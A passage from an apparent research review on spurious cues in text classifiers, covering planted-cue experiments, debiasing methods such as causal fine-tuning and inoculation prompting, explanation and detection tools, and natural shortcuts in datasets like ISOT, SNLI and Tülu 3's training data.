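Both groups tried to isolate the cause using lists of numbers that contained one reliable task feature, a cue with a strength of 0.9 and some noise. Li and colleagues compared two simple linear methods, linear discriminant analysis (generative) and logistic regression (discriminative). With a very consistent task feature and 1,024 noise features, the generative method gave the cue almost no weight after as few as 16 examples. The generative method did worse than the discriminative one when the task feature was four times as variable, and also when there was little noise.

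Kasa and colleagues object that linear discriminant analysis has an unfair advantage because its assumptions match how the data were made. They instead compared two small neural networks, with 17,410 and 18,440 parameters. As they added noise features, the generative network's accuracy fell almost to chance, while the discriminative network lost little accuracy.

More noise helped the generative method in one study and hurt it in the other. In the first, the method already had the correct form for the data, so it only had to estimate a few averages and correlations. In the second, the network also had to learn to model the noise. A generative classifier may resist shortcuts when it models its input well, but language is much harder to model than the lists of numbers in these studies.

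Neither group tested a single planted token, such as a punctuation mark. The result for such a token could well differ from the result for Shakespearean style, which affects almost every word the generative model has to predict.

### Causal fine-tuning

IRM needs at least two environments. Yu and colleagues developed causal fine-tuning for cases with only one. The method keeps an unchanged copy of BERT alongside the copy being fine-tuned and works in four steps:

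1. Train one copy on the labels in the usual way.
2. Learn a set of features, *C*, that is as similar as possible whether it comes from the original or the fine-tuned copy. These features are supposed to represent the stable content of the text.
3. Learn a second set, Φ, from the word vectors at the model's input. These are supposed to represent surface details such as a planted suffix.
4. Predict the label from a text's own *C* combined with the Φ of other texts in the same batch, and average over 20 random reshufflings.

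In simplified form, the prediction is

*P*(*y* | do(*x*)) = Σ *P*(*y* | *C*, Φ′) *P*(Φ′),

where the sum is over the possible surface features Φ′ and "do" indicates that the formula estimates the effect of setting the text, as in an experiment. Because the surface features come from other texts, a text's own suffix can't affect the prediction through Φ. It can still affect it through *C*, if the separation is imperfect.

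Yu and colleagues trained on 5,000 reviews per class with a cue strength of 0.9. The table shows F1 scores on test reviews where the cue indicated the correct label only 10% of the time. Two of the comparison methods are general techniques, not specific to shortcuts. Weight averaging combines the model's parameters from several points in training, and interpolation averages the fine-tuned parameters with the original ones.

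| Method | Suffix, Yelp | Suffix, Amazon | Source name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 49.2 | 49.3 | 37.8 |
| Interpolation | 55.9 | 50.4 | 31.8 |
| Weight averaging | 62.9 | 59.8 | 47.4 |
| Causal fine-tuning | 58.4 | 56.4 | 49.2 |

Causal fine-tuning beat standard fine-tuning by 7 to 11 points, but weight averaging was better with both suffix cues. These are the two methods whose scores fell sharply in the earlier experiment, where causal fine-tuning led by 1.3 points with four times as much suffix and by less than 0.1 with eight times as much. Yu and colleagues interpret this as an advantage under severe shifts, but the lead at eight times is negligible.

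The lead is also small when the cue is the source name. In tests where the source name was right 70% or 50% of the time, the difference between causal fine-tuning and weight averaging was well within what chance could produce. When the name was right 10% of the time, the lead was 1.8 points, but Yu and colleagues give no significance test for it. All four methods scored below 50 in that test, and guessing would score about 50, so even the best method still relied heavily on the cue.

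When they replaced the original copy of BERT with a second view from the fine-tuned copy, the F1 score fell from 49.2 to 37.2, about the same as with standard fine-tuning. This supports their account of how the method works, since the comparison with the original model seems to be essential. But the method's advantage over standard fine-tuning shrank as the training set grew, and became insignificant at around 7,000 reviews per class.

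### Describing the cue in the prompt

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested a method in which the training prompt instructs the model to use the shortcut and the test prompt leaves that instruction out. If the instruction already makes the model follow the cue, training puts little pressure on the model to learn to follow it without the instruction.

In one experiment, Llama 3 8B Instruct was trained to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. The training reviews were selected so that those mentioning the restaurant's ambiance all had ratings of 3 or 4, and the rest had ratings of 0, 1 or 2. Each prompt also listed the topics of the review, which made the pattern easier to learn. In the test data, reviews that mentioned ambiance had the lower ratings.

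A typical instruction was "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews." The best of six such instructions recovered most of the accuracy the model had lost by training on the biased data. Even the worst did much better than adding a warning against the shortcut only at test time. Instructions about the wrong feature, such as food or shoe size, helped much less, so the difference between training and test prompts doesn't by itself explain the result. The method also worked with food as the cue and no topic list.

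Wichers and colleagues suggest a rough formula for the effect:

change in reliance without the instruction ≈ *k* × (reliance that fits the training data − reliance the instruction already produces).

The factor *k* indicates how much of what the model learns with the instruction carries over to prompts without it. The formula predicts that the instructions that make an untrained model rely most on the cue should protect best. This was tested by measuring the untrained model's reliance gap with each instruction. The correlation between this gap and accuracy after training was 0.90.

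The main limitation of inoculation is that someone has to know the shortcut to describe it. The inoculated model also relied on the cue more than a model with ordinary training when the test prompt included the instruction. Because the cue was perfectly reliable in training, the data contained no low-rated reviews that mentioned ambiance. The model's ability to rate such reviews must have come largely from earlier training, which a small classifier trained from scratch would lack.

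### How far the ranking depends on the cue

Yu and colleagues' results show that a small change in the cue can reorder the methods. Interpolation beat standard fine-tuning by almost 7 points with the suffix on Yelp, but lost to it by 6 with the source name. Weight averaging and causal fine-tuning also changed places. Both cues were meaningless strings attached to "the" and "and", and they were equally strong in training. However, the reviews differed, and the amount of cue may have differed too, since an example in the paper repeats the source name three times at each function word. An effect of the amount would fit the suffix experiments, where weight averaging lost its lead when there was more of the cue.

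The ranking of IRM and standard training was more stable in the main results of Grunenwald and colleagues, where IRM did better on reversed text all nine times. But in all those tests IRM had two environments with different cue strengths, and the ranking changed on AG News when the labels were correct. Earlier results for A2R, a method that selects whole sentences, fit the same pattern. A2R resisted place-name cues, which it could leave out, but not writing-style cues.

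The methods also use different amounts of information about the spurious cue. IRM uses environments that reveal which feature is unstable, inoculation prompting uses a description of the cue, and causal fine-tuning uses neither. A fair comparison would have to include simple alternatives that use the same information. For example, an experimenter who can describe an added punctuation mark to the model could instead delete the mark.

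An experiment with one cue at one strength can show that a method reduces reliance on that cue, but it can't support a general ranking of methods. To support one, the same methods would have to keep their order across cues that differ in kind, amount and strength, with and without label noise, and with settings chosen without looking at the reversed test set. None of these studies meets all of those conditions.

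## Testing whether tools can find the cue

Researchers also plant cues to test explanation tools, which are meant to reveal what a classifier relies on. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues show why such tests are useful. They applied four standard tools to a BERT classifier's prediction for an SST-2 sentence containing the word "eastwood". One tool gave the name the highest score in the sentence, two gave it the lowest, and one put it in the middle. Nobody could tell which tool was right without knowing how much the classifier relied on the name. With a planted token, researchers can confirm that the classifier relies on it, then check whether each tool finds it.

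Comparing a tool's output with the words people mark as important doesn't show whether the tool is right, because people mark the words that ought to decide the label, which may not be the ones the model used. For this reason, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution tools, still recommends the planted-cue protocol.

### Planting a token and ranking the words

The tools in this study are salience methods, which give each token in a text a score for its importance to the prediction. The protocol has six steps:

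1. Choose a type of cue.
2. Add altered examples to a real dataset, with labels that follow the cue, and build a test set in which every text contains the cue.
3. Train one model on the mixed data and another on the original data.
4. Check that the first model learned the cue.
5. Have each salience method rank the tokens in the test texts.
6. Count how often the planted tokens are at the top.

Bastings and colleagues used three types of cue, all made of special tokens that did not occur in the original data:

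- **Single token:** "#0" or "#1" gives the label.
- **Token in context:** "#0" or "#1" gives the label only if a third special token is also in the text.
- **Ordered pair:** both "#0" and "#1" are in the text, and whichever comes first gives the label.

Real shortcuts can also involve several tokens. In film reviews, "3 out of 10" predicts a negative label, but "3" alone does not.

The researchers planted each cue in SST-2, in longer film reviews from IMDB and in a set of Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. Adding the altered examples made each dataset 20% larger. They then trained BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network that processes text one word at a time.

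In the step 4 check, models trained on the mixed data scored at least 99.7% on texts with the cue, while models trained on the original data scored 50% on the same texts. The other words were therefore useless for predicting these labels, so the models trained on the mixed data must have used the planted tokens. Their accuracy on the unaltered test sets fell by at most 0.6 points.

The main score is precision, the share of the top *k* tokens that belong to the cue, where *k* is 1 for single-token cues and 2 for the others. A second score, mean rank, measures how far down the list one must go to find every token of the cue.

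### How the rankings of the tools changed

Three of the methods use gradients, which measure how much the model's output would change if a word's vector changed slightly. A gradient has one component for each number in the vector, so it must be reduced to a single score, such as its length (the L2 norm) or the mean of its components. Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the word's vector. Integrated gradients averages gradients along a path from a neutral baseline text to the real one. LIME, the fourth method, hides random sets of words and fits a simple linear model to the resulting predictions.

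The table shows precision on SST-2 for some of the versions tested.

| Method | LSTM, single | LSTM, in context | LSTM, ordered | BERT, single | BERT, in context | BERT, ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
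| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

Gradient length was almost perfect at finding the cues in BERT but found only about half of the two-token cues in the LSTM. Gradient times input did much better on the LSTM than on BERT. Even on the LSTM, its precision on the longer IMDB reviews fell from 1.00 for a single token to 0.35 for a token in context.

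Small technical choices mattered as much as the choice of method. Taking the mean of the gradient lets positive and negative components cancel, which probably explains why the mean did poorly. Bastings and colleagues think this is why Pezeshkpour and colleagues, who used the mean, found single-token cues in SST-2 only 12% to 13% of the time. With integrated gradients on BERT, precision for ordered pairs in SST-2 was 0.71 with one choice of baseline and output and 0.10 with another.

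Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences in the table mean little. The two-token results also depend on the assumption that the model relies equally on both tokens. The accuracy check shows that the tokens decide the label together, but the model may still rely more on one of them. A method that ranks only that token at the top scores 0.50, even if it describes the model correctly.

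### Searching without knowing the cue

Precision measures whether a known token is near the top of a list. Someone debugging a real classifier doesn't know which token to look for and has to notice a pattern across many lists.

*Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience* (2022) tests a way to find two-token cues planted in SST-2. The method describes each test text by its salience scores and groups similar texts. With gradient length as the score, one group contained all 227 texts with the full cue and no others. A person who read a few texts from that group would probably spot the strange tokens quickly.

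Results for images were less encouraging. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested three kinds of explanation on models that demonstrably relied on planted artefacts. The explanations were ineffective when the user did not already know the artefact, especially when it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Methods that highlight parts of the input also sometimes indicated reliance on an artefact that the model did not use. Tests that include only models that learned the cue cannot detect such false alarms. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more favourable conclusion about some explanation methods, and proposes a score for comparing different kinds when the cue is unknown.

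Other tools search the dataset instead of the model. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes one that breaks a language model's representation of each text into many features, then looks for pairs of features that often occur together but have unrelated meanings. The researchers planted such pairs in 0.1% to 1% of 10,000 texts, and the tool recovered them. A language model given the same texts in ten batches of 1,000 usually found each pair at least once, but unreliably. At the lowest rate, each batch contained only about one planted text, so the language model had almost no chance of detecting a repeated pattern.

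These planted correlations were between features of the text, so finding them doesn't show that a classifier would use them.

### Attention as a warning sign

Mateos Salles and colleagues, who had controlled a model's predictions with a single date, looked for traces of the cue in its attention. Attention weights determine how much information the model takes from each token. If *aᵢ* is the share of attention on token *i*, the entropy

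*H* = −Σ *aᵢ* log₂ *aᵢ*

is high when attention is spread evenly and low when it is concentrated on a few tokens.

In their example, a film review with planted dates had an entropy of about 6.90, while a review from the other class, without dates, had about 7.60. In all the settings they tested, entropy for the class with the cue was below 95% of that for the other class. As a rule of thumb, they suggest looking more closely at a dataset if one class's entropy is consistently below 95% of the other's, because the dataset may contain a spurious correlation.

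The rule could give a warning when there is no cue, because entropy also depends on text length. An entropy of 7.60 corresponds to even attention over about 194 tokens, and 95% of that value to about 149 tokens, so a class whose texts are 23% shorter could trigger the warning. The rule could also miss a cue that affects both classes equally. In PunctuatedSST-2, every text has a planted mark, so entropy could fall by the same amount in both classes and leave the ratio near 1.

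Elsewhere in the paper, Mateos Salles and colleagues describe the threshold as 95% of a baseline entropy. Comparing each class with a baseline from clean data would help when both classes contain cues, but such data must be available. The attention analysis also focuses on their smallest model and on film reviews.

### Tracing an actor's name through GPT-2

Eshuijs and colleagues used planted actor names to find out which parts of GPT-2 process a shortcut. They focused on a name tied to negative reviews and inserted it into positive ones. They then ran the model on the same review with a neutral name of the same length and stored its internal activations. Next, they reran the review with the planted name, replacing the activations of one component at a time with the stored ones. If the replacement changed the model's preference between the two labels, that component had helped transmit the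 name's effect.

The most important component was an attention head in one of the last layers, and two other heads contributed less. Attention heads move information between tokens. Earlier layers had added information to the representation of the name, and these three heads passed that information to the position where GPT-2 predicts the label. Eshuijs and colleagues conclude that the model makes its decision based on the name before it has processed the whole review.

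To test this account, the researchers copied only the activations along this route from a review with the planted name into one with a neutral name. This reproduced 57% of the name's effect on positive reviews and 69% on negative ones, so the route is a large part of the mechanism but not all of it.

They then built a detection tool called Head-based Token Attribution (HTA). It selects the heads that push most strongly towards either label and gives each token the score

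Σ (attention to the token) × (how far the token's information favours one label),

summed over those heads.

They tested HTA on 1,000 positive reviews per model, each in two versions, one with the planted name and one with a random name. HTA and LIME were about equally good at ranking planted names above random ones, and both did better than integrated gradients. HTA left a wider gap between the scores, which makes it easier to set a threshold. It also needed only one run of the model per text, compared with 3,000 for LIME. This test is easier than the one Bastings and colleagues used, because the tool only has to score planted names above other names, not above every other word in the review.

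Switching off the selected heads reduced the average accuracy loss caused by a misleading name from 30 points to 6, with almost no change in accuracy on the original reviews. The name tied to negative reviews now lowered accuracy on positive reviews by less than a point, but the name tied to positive reviews still lowered accuracy on negative reviews by about 11 points. The fix may have worked better for the name tied to negative reviews because the researchers had used that name to map the mechanism.

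HTA may be less suitable for punctuation cues. Eshuijs and colleagues warn that a model can gather information about a whole sentence at its final full stop. HTA could then give the full stop a high score even if the model based its prediction on the sentence's meaning. The same would be true of an exclamation mark planted there. Running HTA on a second model, trained with the marks placed at random, would show how much of the score comes from the position alone.

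### UNMASK and the word "worst"

UNMASK, the tool that Ravuru and Srivastava presented in 2026, proposes the cues itself:

1. A language model, GPT-4o, reads 5,000 training examples in small batches, without labels. It suggests surface patterns that seem irrelevant to the task and writes each one as a short piece of code that can check any text.
2. The system repairs faulty code and removes duplicates.
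3. Statistical tests on one part of the data identify patterns associated with a label, and the system repeats the tests on another part. It keeps the ten best patterns.
4. The system checks whether the classifier predicts the associated label too often when the pattern is present but the correct label is different.
5. GPT-4o edits the pattern out of texts, and the system makes the before-and-after comparison described earlier. To count as used, a pattern must also shift the classifier's probability by more than 3 points.

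On natural language inference, 625 suggestions led to ten final patterns, which included known shortcuts such as shared words and negation. Ravuru and Srivastava judged the tool by whether it rediscovered such shortcuts. They did not score it on planted cues, so the share of cues it misses is unknown.

GPT-4o would probably have difficulty finding rare cues, because it is instructed to look for patterns that recur within a batch. The actor names that misled GPT-2 were in 0.3% of the training reviews. A sample of 5,000 would contain about 15 such reviews, spread over 125 batches of 40, so the same name would rarely appear twice in a batch.

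On SST-2, all ten final patterns were words or phrases that express an opinion. One was the presence of "best", "terrific", "perfect" or a similar word, and 86% of the texts that matched it were positive. Another was the presence of "worst", "cheap" or "lazy". Five of the ten patterns were common enough for the last test, and by its criterion the classifier used none of them. On average, the edits changed its probabilities by about a quarter of a point.

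Ravuru and Srivastava consider this the right result because sentiment words are part of the task. They also describe these words as correlations the model has learned to ignore, which doesn't follow. The edits had to preserve the opinion, so a review without "worst" still had to be clearly negative. A classifier that relies heavily on "worst" could still get the edited review right by using the remaining words. The test shows that the classifier doesn't need that word, but it can give the same result for a genuine feature the model uses as for a spurious one it ignores.

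Toxicity detection shows how much the word "spurious" depends on judgement. Insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" were the pattern with the largest effect. Editing them out lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 67 points, although the edits often removed other patterns too. An insult is arguably part of what makes a comment toxic, just as "worst" is part of what makes a review negative, but UNMASK lists insults as a spurious feature.

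### Probes that found a random word

A cue can mislead a detection tool even when it is uncorrelated with the label. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, using tools meant to discover a language model's knowledge without labelled examples.

One such tool, contrast-consistent search, takes a film review and adds either "positive" or "negative" as its sentiment. It then trains a probe on the model's internal activations for the two versions. If *p*₊ and *p*₋ are the probabilities the probe gives to the two statements being true, training minimises

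(*p*₊ − (1 − *p*₋))² + min(*p*₊, *p*₋)².

The first term is small when the probabilities add up to 1, and the second is small when one of them is close to 0. The hope is that a probe with these properties will indicate which statement the model represents as true.

Farquhar and colleagues proved that any yes-or-no feature of the reviews can satisfy the formula equally well. For example, a probe could set *p*₊ to 1 and *p*₋ to 0 for every review with a certain word, and do the reverse for all others. Both terms would then be zero, whatever else the reviews contained.

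They tested this by adding "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. The unsupervised methods predicted sentiment well without these words, but their accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%, or chance, when the words were added. Two simpler methods reliably separated the prompts by the added word, and many of the contrast-consistent probes did so with 100% accuracy. The words had no connection with sentiment, so their effect came from their prominence in the activations, which is similar to a cue's availability in ordinary training.

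Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that real data are unlikely to contain such a drastic feature. They got similar results when they added something more natural, a sentence giving the opinion of a character named Alice. The probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) followed up with more methods and more realistic data in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. One task was to identify which of two solutions to a math problem was correct, after the researchers had altered one of them, chosen at random. When they added a character who agreed with that solution, most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. Extra punctuation changed accuracy by less than 5 points for most methods, and a change of tense by less than 2.

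The punctuation result is much weaker than the "Banana" result, possibly because of the cue's position. Farquhar and colleagues put the word at the end of the prompt, after the proposed label, where it may have had an unusually large effect on the activations.

Canavan and colleagues also tested features that nobody had planted. When they asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods gave answers that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. An obvious mark affected these methods less than a property spread through the meaning of a sentence did.

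### From a planted token to a diffuse cue

Success with a planted token is weak evidence that a tool can find a diffuse cue, such as a formal writing style. Gradient times input did worse on the LSTM when the cue grew from one token to two. A style has no fixed set of tokens, so precision doesn't apply. A tool might highlight "mouthfeel" and "whilst" in a formal beer review, and a reader could easily take both for ordinary vocabulary.

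The other tools have similar limits. A style that affects every word may not concentrate attention, so the entropy rule could miss it, and HTA would spread its scores over many tokens. Ravuru and Srivastava say UNMASK cannot detect style or topic biases because it can only find patterns that simple code can check.

Failure is more informative, because a tool that misses "#0" when the model's predictions depend on it is unlikely to find a subtler cue in the same model. This doesn't hold for every tool, since one that looks for differences in overall style might overlook a single token.

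Tools need to be scored differently when the cue is diffuse. An experimenter could train several pairs of models on the same reviews, rewritten so that style is correlated with the label for one model in each pair and unrelated to it for the other. People who don't know the cue would then use the tool to identify which model had learned a shortcut and describe the shortcut. Their success rate would measure detection, and any shortcuts they reported in the models trained on unrelated styles would count as false alarms.

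## Whether the results carry over to natural shortcuts

Nearly all the results so far come from deliberately altered text. Critics point to four differences between a planted cue and a natural shortcut such as "Spielberg". The planted cue is easier to spot, it predicts the label more strongly and in more texts, it is usually the only one, and an experimenter can delete it without changing what the text means. Any of these differences could make a model behave differently in the experiment than it would on unaltered data.

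### Planted cues are too obvious

Some natural shortcuts are as crude as the simple added marks and words that Zhou and colleagues call unrealistic. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, audited ISOT, a popular fake news dataset that combines 21,417 articles from the news agency Reuters with 23,481 from websites that fact-checkers had flagged. The agency's name appears in 99.21% of the real articles, usually in the opening line, and in 0.04% of the fake ones. More than 99.9% of the articles that contain the name are therefore real, which makes it a stronger cue than most planted marks.

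ISOT also has a subject field, with values such as "worldnews" for real articles and "left-news" for fake ones. No value occurs in both classes. A classifier that used only this field labelled every test article correctly.

The objection still has some force. People find obvious shortcuts more easily than subtle ones, so the known natural shortcuts are a biased sample, and nobody knows how many of the undiscovered ones resemble a planted punctuation mark. Experimenters can also plant subtler cues. When Zhou and colleagues did this, BERT relied on an author's style about as much as on the word "honestly".

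### Planted cues are too strong and too common

Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Debiasing*, compared benchmarks built to contain a spurious correlation with datasets that people had collected for other purposes. They measured the bias of a feature *a*, such as the presence of a certain name, by how much it changes the distribution of labels:

bias magnitude of *a* = KL(P(*Y*), P(*Y* | *a*)).

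KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they differ. The researchers then calculated the share of examples with at least one feature above a chosen threshold. This measure is narrower than cue prevalence because it leaves out weak cues.

With a threshold of 0.1, the share was 100% in the constructed benchmarks. It was 8% in COCO, a collection of photographs in which skateboards appear more often with men, and 15% in COMPAS, a set of court records in which race is correlated with a predicted risk of reoffending. In a balanced two-class dataset, this threshold corresponds to a cue strength of about 0.71, if the logarithm is natural. Neither COCO nor COMPAS is a text dataset, but Kuang and colleagues report that real-world bias magnitudes were lower across different types of data.

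There is also a mathematical reason to expect natural cues to affect fewer examples. Suppose a name occurs in 5% of reviews, 90% of those reviews are positive, and half of all reviews are positive. The share of positive reviews among those without the name is then

(0.50 − 0.05 × 0.90)/0.95 ≈ 48%.

The name is a strong cue, but its absence is almost uninformative. Kuang and colleagues prove more generally that both values of a two-valued cue can be strong predictors only if each value is about as common as the label it goes with. PunctuatedSST-2 meets this condition because each mark appears in about half of the texts. A natural shortcut would meet it only by coincidence, or because of how someone assembled the dataset, as with ISOT.

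How common a shortcut is matters for training methods that are supposed to work without any information about it. Many of them first train a model that is meant to rely on the shortcut, then use it to guide the training of a second model. Kuang and colleagues found that these methods fail when shortcuts are less common than in existing benchmarks. A likely reason is that when most texts lack the shortcut, the first model has to learn the task to classify them, so it no longer detects the shortcut well.

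Planted cues can still be used, since an experimenter can make them weaker or rarer. Rare cues can also do harm, as the actors' names in 0.3% of film reviews showed. Natural shortcuts can be both rare and very strong. *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* (Serrano, Dodge and Smith, 2023) gives an example from SNLI, a dataset for natural language inference. Of the training pairs that contain the word "nobody", 2,368 have the label "contradiction" and only 13 have another label. That is a cue strength of 0.995, in about 0.4% of the training data. The usual planted cue is weaker and far more common.

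### Real datasets contain thousands of cues

"Nobody" is one of many words in SNLI that are correlated with a label, and a single sentence pair can contain several of them. Serrano and colleagues tested the combined effect of such words in three datasets. They chose tasks in which no single word should decide the label, such as judging whether two questions on the website Quora ask the same thing. Their test had three steps:

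1. For each label, find the 50 words most strongly associated with it in the training data, leaving out very common words such as "the".
2. Take the test examples that contain any of these words, and compare accuracy on examples with a word's usual label to accuracy on examples with a different one. An example with several of the words can belong to both groups.
3. Shuffle the model's correct and incorrect answers among the examples to calculate how often chance alone would produce so large a difference.

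Three RoBERTa models were fine-tuned on each dataset. The probability of a chance result was at most 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁷ for SNLI and the Quora questions, but it ranged from 0.006 to 0.053 for QNLI, so the evidence from QNLI was much weaker.

Next, the researchers tried to remove the correlations by weighting the training examples so that every word with at least 100 occurrences would be about equally common under each label. This reduced the average imbalance in all three datasets, but not in a fourth, MultiNLI. Models trained on the reweighted data were somewhat less biased, but there was still strong evidence that they favoured the words' usual labels. The weighting also strengthened the correlations between two-word phrases and labels.

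The word "nobody" suggests how this can happen. Spreading it evenly over SNLI's three labels would mean giving the 13 exceptions two-thirds of the total weight. Each would then count, on average, about 364 times as much as one of the 2,368 contradictions. Any phrase that happens to occur in a few of those 13 pairs would become strongly correlated with their labels. The real weights will differ because they have to balance thousands of words at once, but the problem is the same.

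A planted cue has no such substitutes, so if an experimenter balances it across the labels, the rest of the text contains no trace of the old correlation. A training method can therefore succeed with one planted cue and still fail on natural data, where a model that stops using one word can use a phrase that occurs alongside it. Planting several overlapping cues would test this better, but few experiments do so.

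The natural test has a weakness too, because it compares accuracy on different examples. Pairs with an unusual label may be harder for other reasons, or may be mislabeled. With a planted cue, the experimenter can test the same sentence with each mark.

### Some cues cannot be deleted

Serrano and colleagues cite a 2021 argument by Gardner and colleagues that no single word is enough to determine the label in any task that requires understanding language. By this standard, even the correlation between "wonderful" and positive reviews is suspect, because a review can say "hardly wonderful". Serrano and colleagues apply the argument only to tasks where it is fairly uncontroversial.

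A word can be an unreliable cue and still be necessary. For example, "not" is more common in negative reviews, but a classifier has to interpret it in context, because always counting it as negative gets "not bad" wrong and ignoring it gets "not good" wrong. An experiment with a planted exclamation mark can't test this ability, since ignoring the mark is always correct. A training method that removes all influence of a cue would appear to work very well in that experiment but could damage a classifier if the cue were "not".

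Other shortcuts are hard to delete because they are spread throughout the text. Verma removed the subject field, the agency's name and duplicate articles from ISOT, then retrained a simple classifier based on word counts. Its F1 score was 0.981, only slightly below the 0.994 it reached with the unfiltered article text. Removing the 1,000 most influential remaining words lowered it to 0.926. After losing an almost perfect cue, the classifier could still recognise the publisher's style from these words, which included "said" and weekday names, typical of agency reports, and "video" and "featured", typical of web pages.

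The original classifier may still have relied on the agency's name, because a classifier can use a cue when it is available and learn a substitute when it isn't. Removing a planted mark usually fixes a model that relies on it, but removing the agency's name from ISOT may not.

A planted token is a reasonable stand-in for names, source tags and formatting, which are easier to separate from the content than negation and style are. Negation and style need their own experiments, in which the cue is harder to control. For instance, Klein's edits to negation changed how negative the reviews were.

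### What control makes possible

Natural data often support several explanations of the same failure. Haroon (2026), in *When Benchmarks Mislead*, fine-tuned a multilingual model on Ax-to-Grind, a collection of Urdu news in which fake articles average 117 words and real ones 35. The model then labelled 13,350 of the 13,388 articles in a second collection as fake, although half of them were real. (The paper gives a macro F1 of 0.005 for this test. That is probably the score for the "real" class alone, because calling every article fake would give a macro F1 of about 0.33.)

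Haroon concludes that the model had learned to treat long articles as fake, since articles in the second collection average about 165 words in both classes. This is plausible, but the collections also differ in their sources and topics. When Haroon cut the Ax-to-Grind articles to 50 words and trained a new model on them, F1 on that collection fell only from 0.929 to 0.922. This doesn't settle whether the first model relied on length, because many fake articles would still be longer than the typical real one, and Haroon did not test the new model on the second collection. A more conclusive experiment would plant the length cue by adding neutral text to randomly chosen articles, so that length is tied to the label in one training set but not in another, and then compare the two models.

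The second of three main arguments for planted cues, after control, is that a single failure, even on an unrealistic cue, is enough to refute a general claim. For example, one classifier that scores well on ordinary test data but follows a misplaced exclamation mark to the wrong label disproves the claim that high accuracy on such data proves a model has learned the task.

Natural data can produce the same failure. Verma trained DistilBERT on one set of ISOT topics and tested it on others. Its F1 score was 0.9995 on the validation data, which came from the training topics, but 0.259 on the test data, where it labelled almost everything as fake. Part of the drop came from the share of fake articles falling from 46% to 12%. With the original share restored, the F1 score was 0.689, compared with 0.943 for the best simple word-count classifier. Labelling everything as fake would have given about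 0.63. The failure barely appeared when the data was split by date, probably because the publishers' styles did not change much over the period.

Verma also tested three ISOT-trained classifiers on LIAR, a dataset of short political statements checked by the website PolitiFact. The classifiers ranked false statements above true ones only 54% to 57% of the time, where 50% is chance. This is strong evidence that they had learned little about truth in general. However, LIAR statements average 18 words and ISOT articles average more than 400, so the change of format could explain part of the failure.

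The third argument is that planted cues help researchers isolate a mechanism. Yu and colleagues could repeat a suffix more often without making it a better predictor, and Eshuijs and colleagues could swap one actor's name for another and trace the effect through GPT-2. Researchers usually cannot vary length, topic and publisher one at a time in a natural news dataset.

### Natural cues in a chatbot's training data

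Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, describe natural shortcuts that closely resemble planted cues. They studied Tülu 3, an open language model with publicly released training data. Developers often assemble such data from many smaller datasets, each meant to teach a particular skill, and a dataset's formatting can become a cue for the behaviour it teaches.

More than 100,000 of Tülu 3's training examples contain a maths question in two numbered parts. The phrase "I hope it is correct" appears in 93% of the answers to these questions, and Tülu 3 learned to end its own answers to two-part questions with it. The cue is the format of the question, which triggers the phrase.

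Murray and colleagues then trained models on different amounts of this data, with and without the phrase. When the data did not contain the phrase, the models never produced it, which rules out earlier training as the source. Adding two-part questions without the phrase made the models produce it less often, much as counterexamples weaken a planted cue.

Other cues reduced accuracy. In one of the maths datasets, 23% of the questions contained LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, compared with 0.07% in the others. In the same dataset, 65% of the answers used a Python program for algebra that Tülu 3 can't run. When the researchers added LaTeX to questions from another dataset without changing their meaning, Tülu 3 used this program 50% more often, made up the program's output and got more answers wrong. The effect persisted after a later stage of training that rewarded correct answers.

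In another test, they rewrote 1,500 reasoning questions in the format of Tülu 3's data-extraction exercises, many of which call for one-word answers. Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter on average and its accuracy fell by 14%. Qwen2-7B, a model with different training data, changed little, so the new format had not simply made the questions harder.

A third cue came from only about 250 examples that teach Tülu 3 to reject false claims about inventions, such as that James Watt invented the airplane. The model also began to deny true claims in the same format, such as that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Removing the examples or adding true claims with correct answers reduced the errors.

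The correlation in these experiments arose by accident, so the experiments avoid the objection that no real dataset would contain such a cue. The researchers planted the cue in test questions and, for two of the behaviours, also changed the training data to confirm the cause.

Murray and colleagues found these cases with a search tool designed to find failures, so the cases can't show how common the shortcuts are. They also found similar errors in closed models from 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, denied that 5 + 8 = 13 and then gave 13 as the correct answer. Without access to the training data, nobody outside the developer can check whether a shortcut caused this.

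### Do benchmarks agree on the best method?

Someone who chooses a training method because it resisted a planted cue assumes that it will also do well on natural data. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) tested how well benchmarks agree, using 22 methods and mostly image datasets. In previously published results, the best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++. Waterbirds has a planted cue, because its creators pasted birds onto land or water backgrounds, while NICO++ contains ordinary photographs of objects in different settings.

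Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for a valid benchmark:

- Standard training must do worse on some groups than on others. Otherwise there is no problem to solve.
- Different methods must get different scores.
- The benchmark must agree more with benchmarks that pose a similar problem than with those that pose a different one.

The third requirement needs a measure of similarity. For this, Bell and colleagues train the same model twice, once in the standard way and once with more weight on rare combinations of label and cue. They then compare how probable each version considers the correct labels in the worst group:

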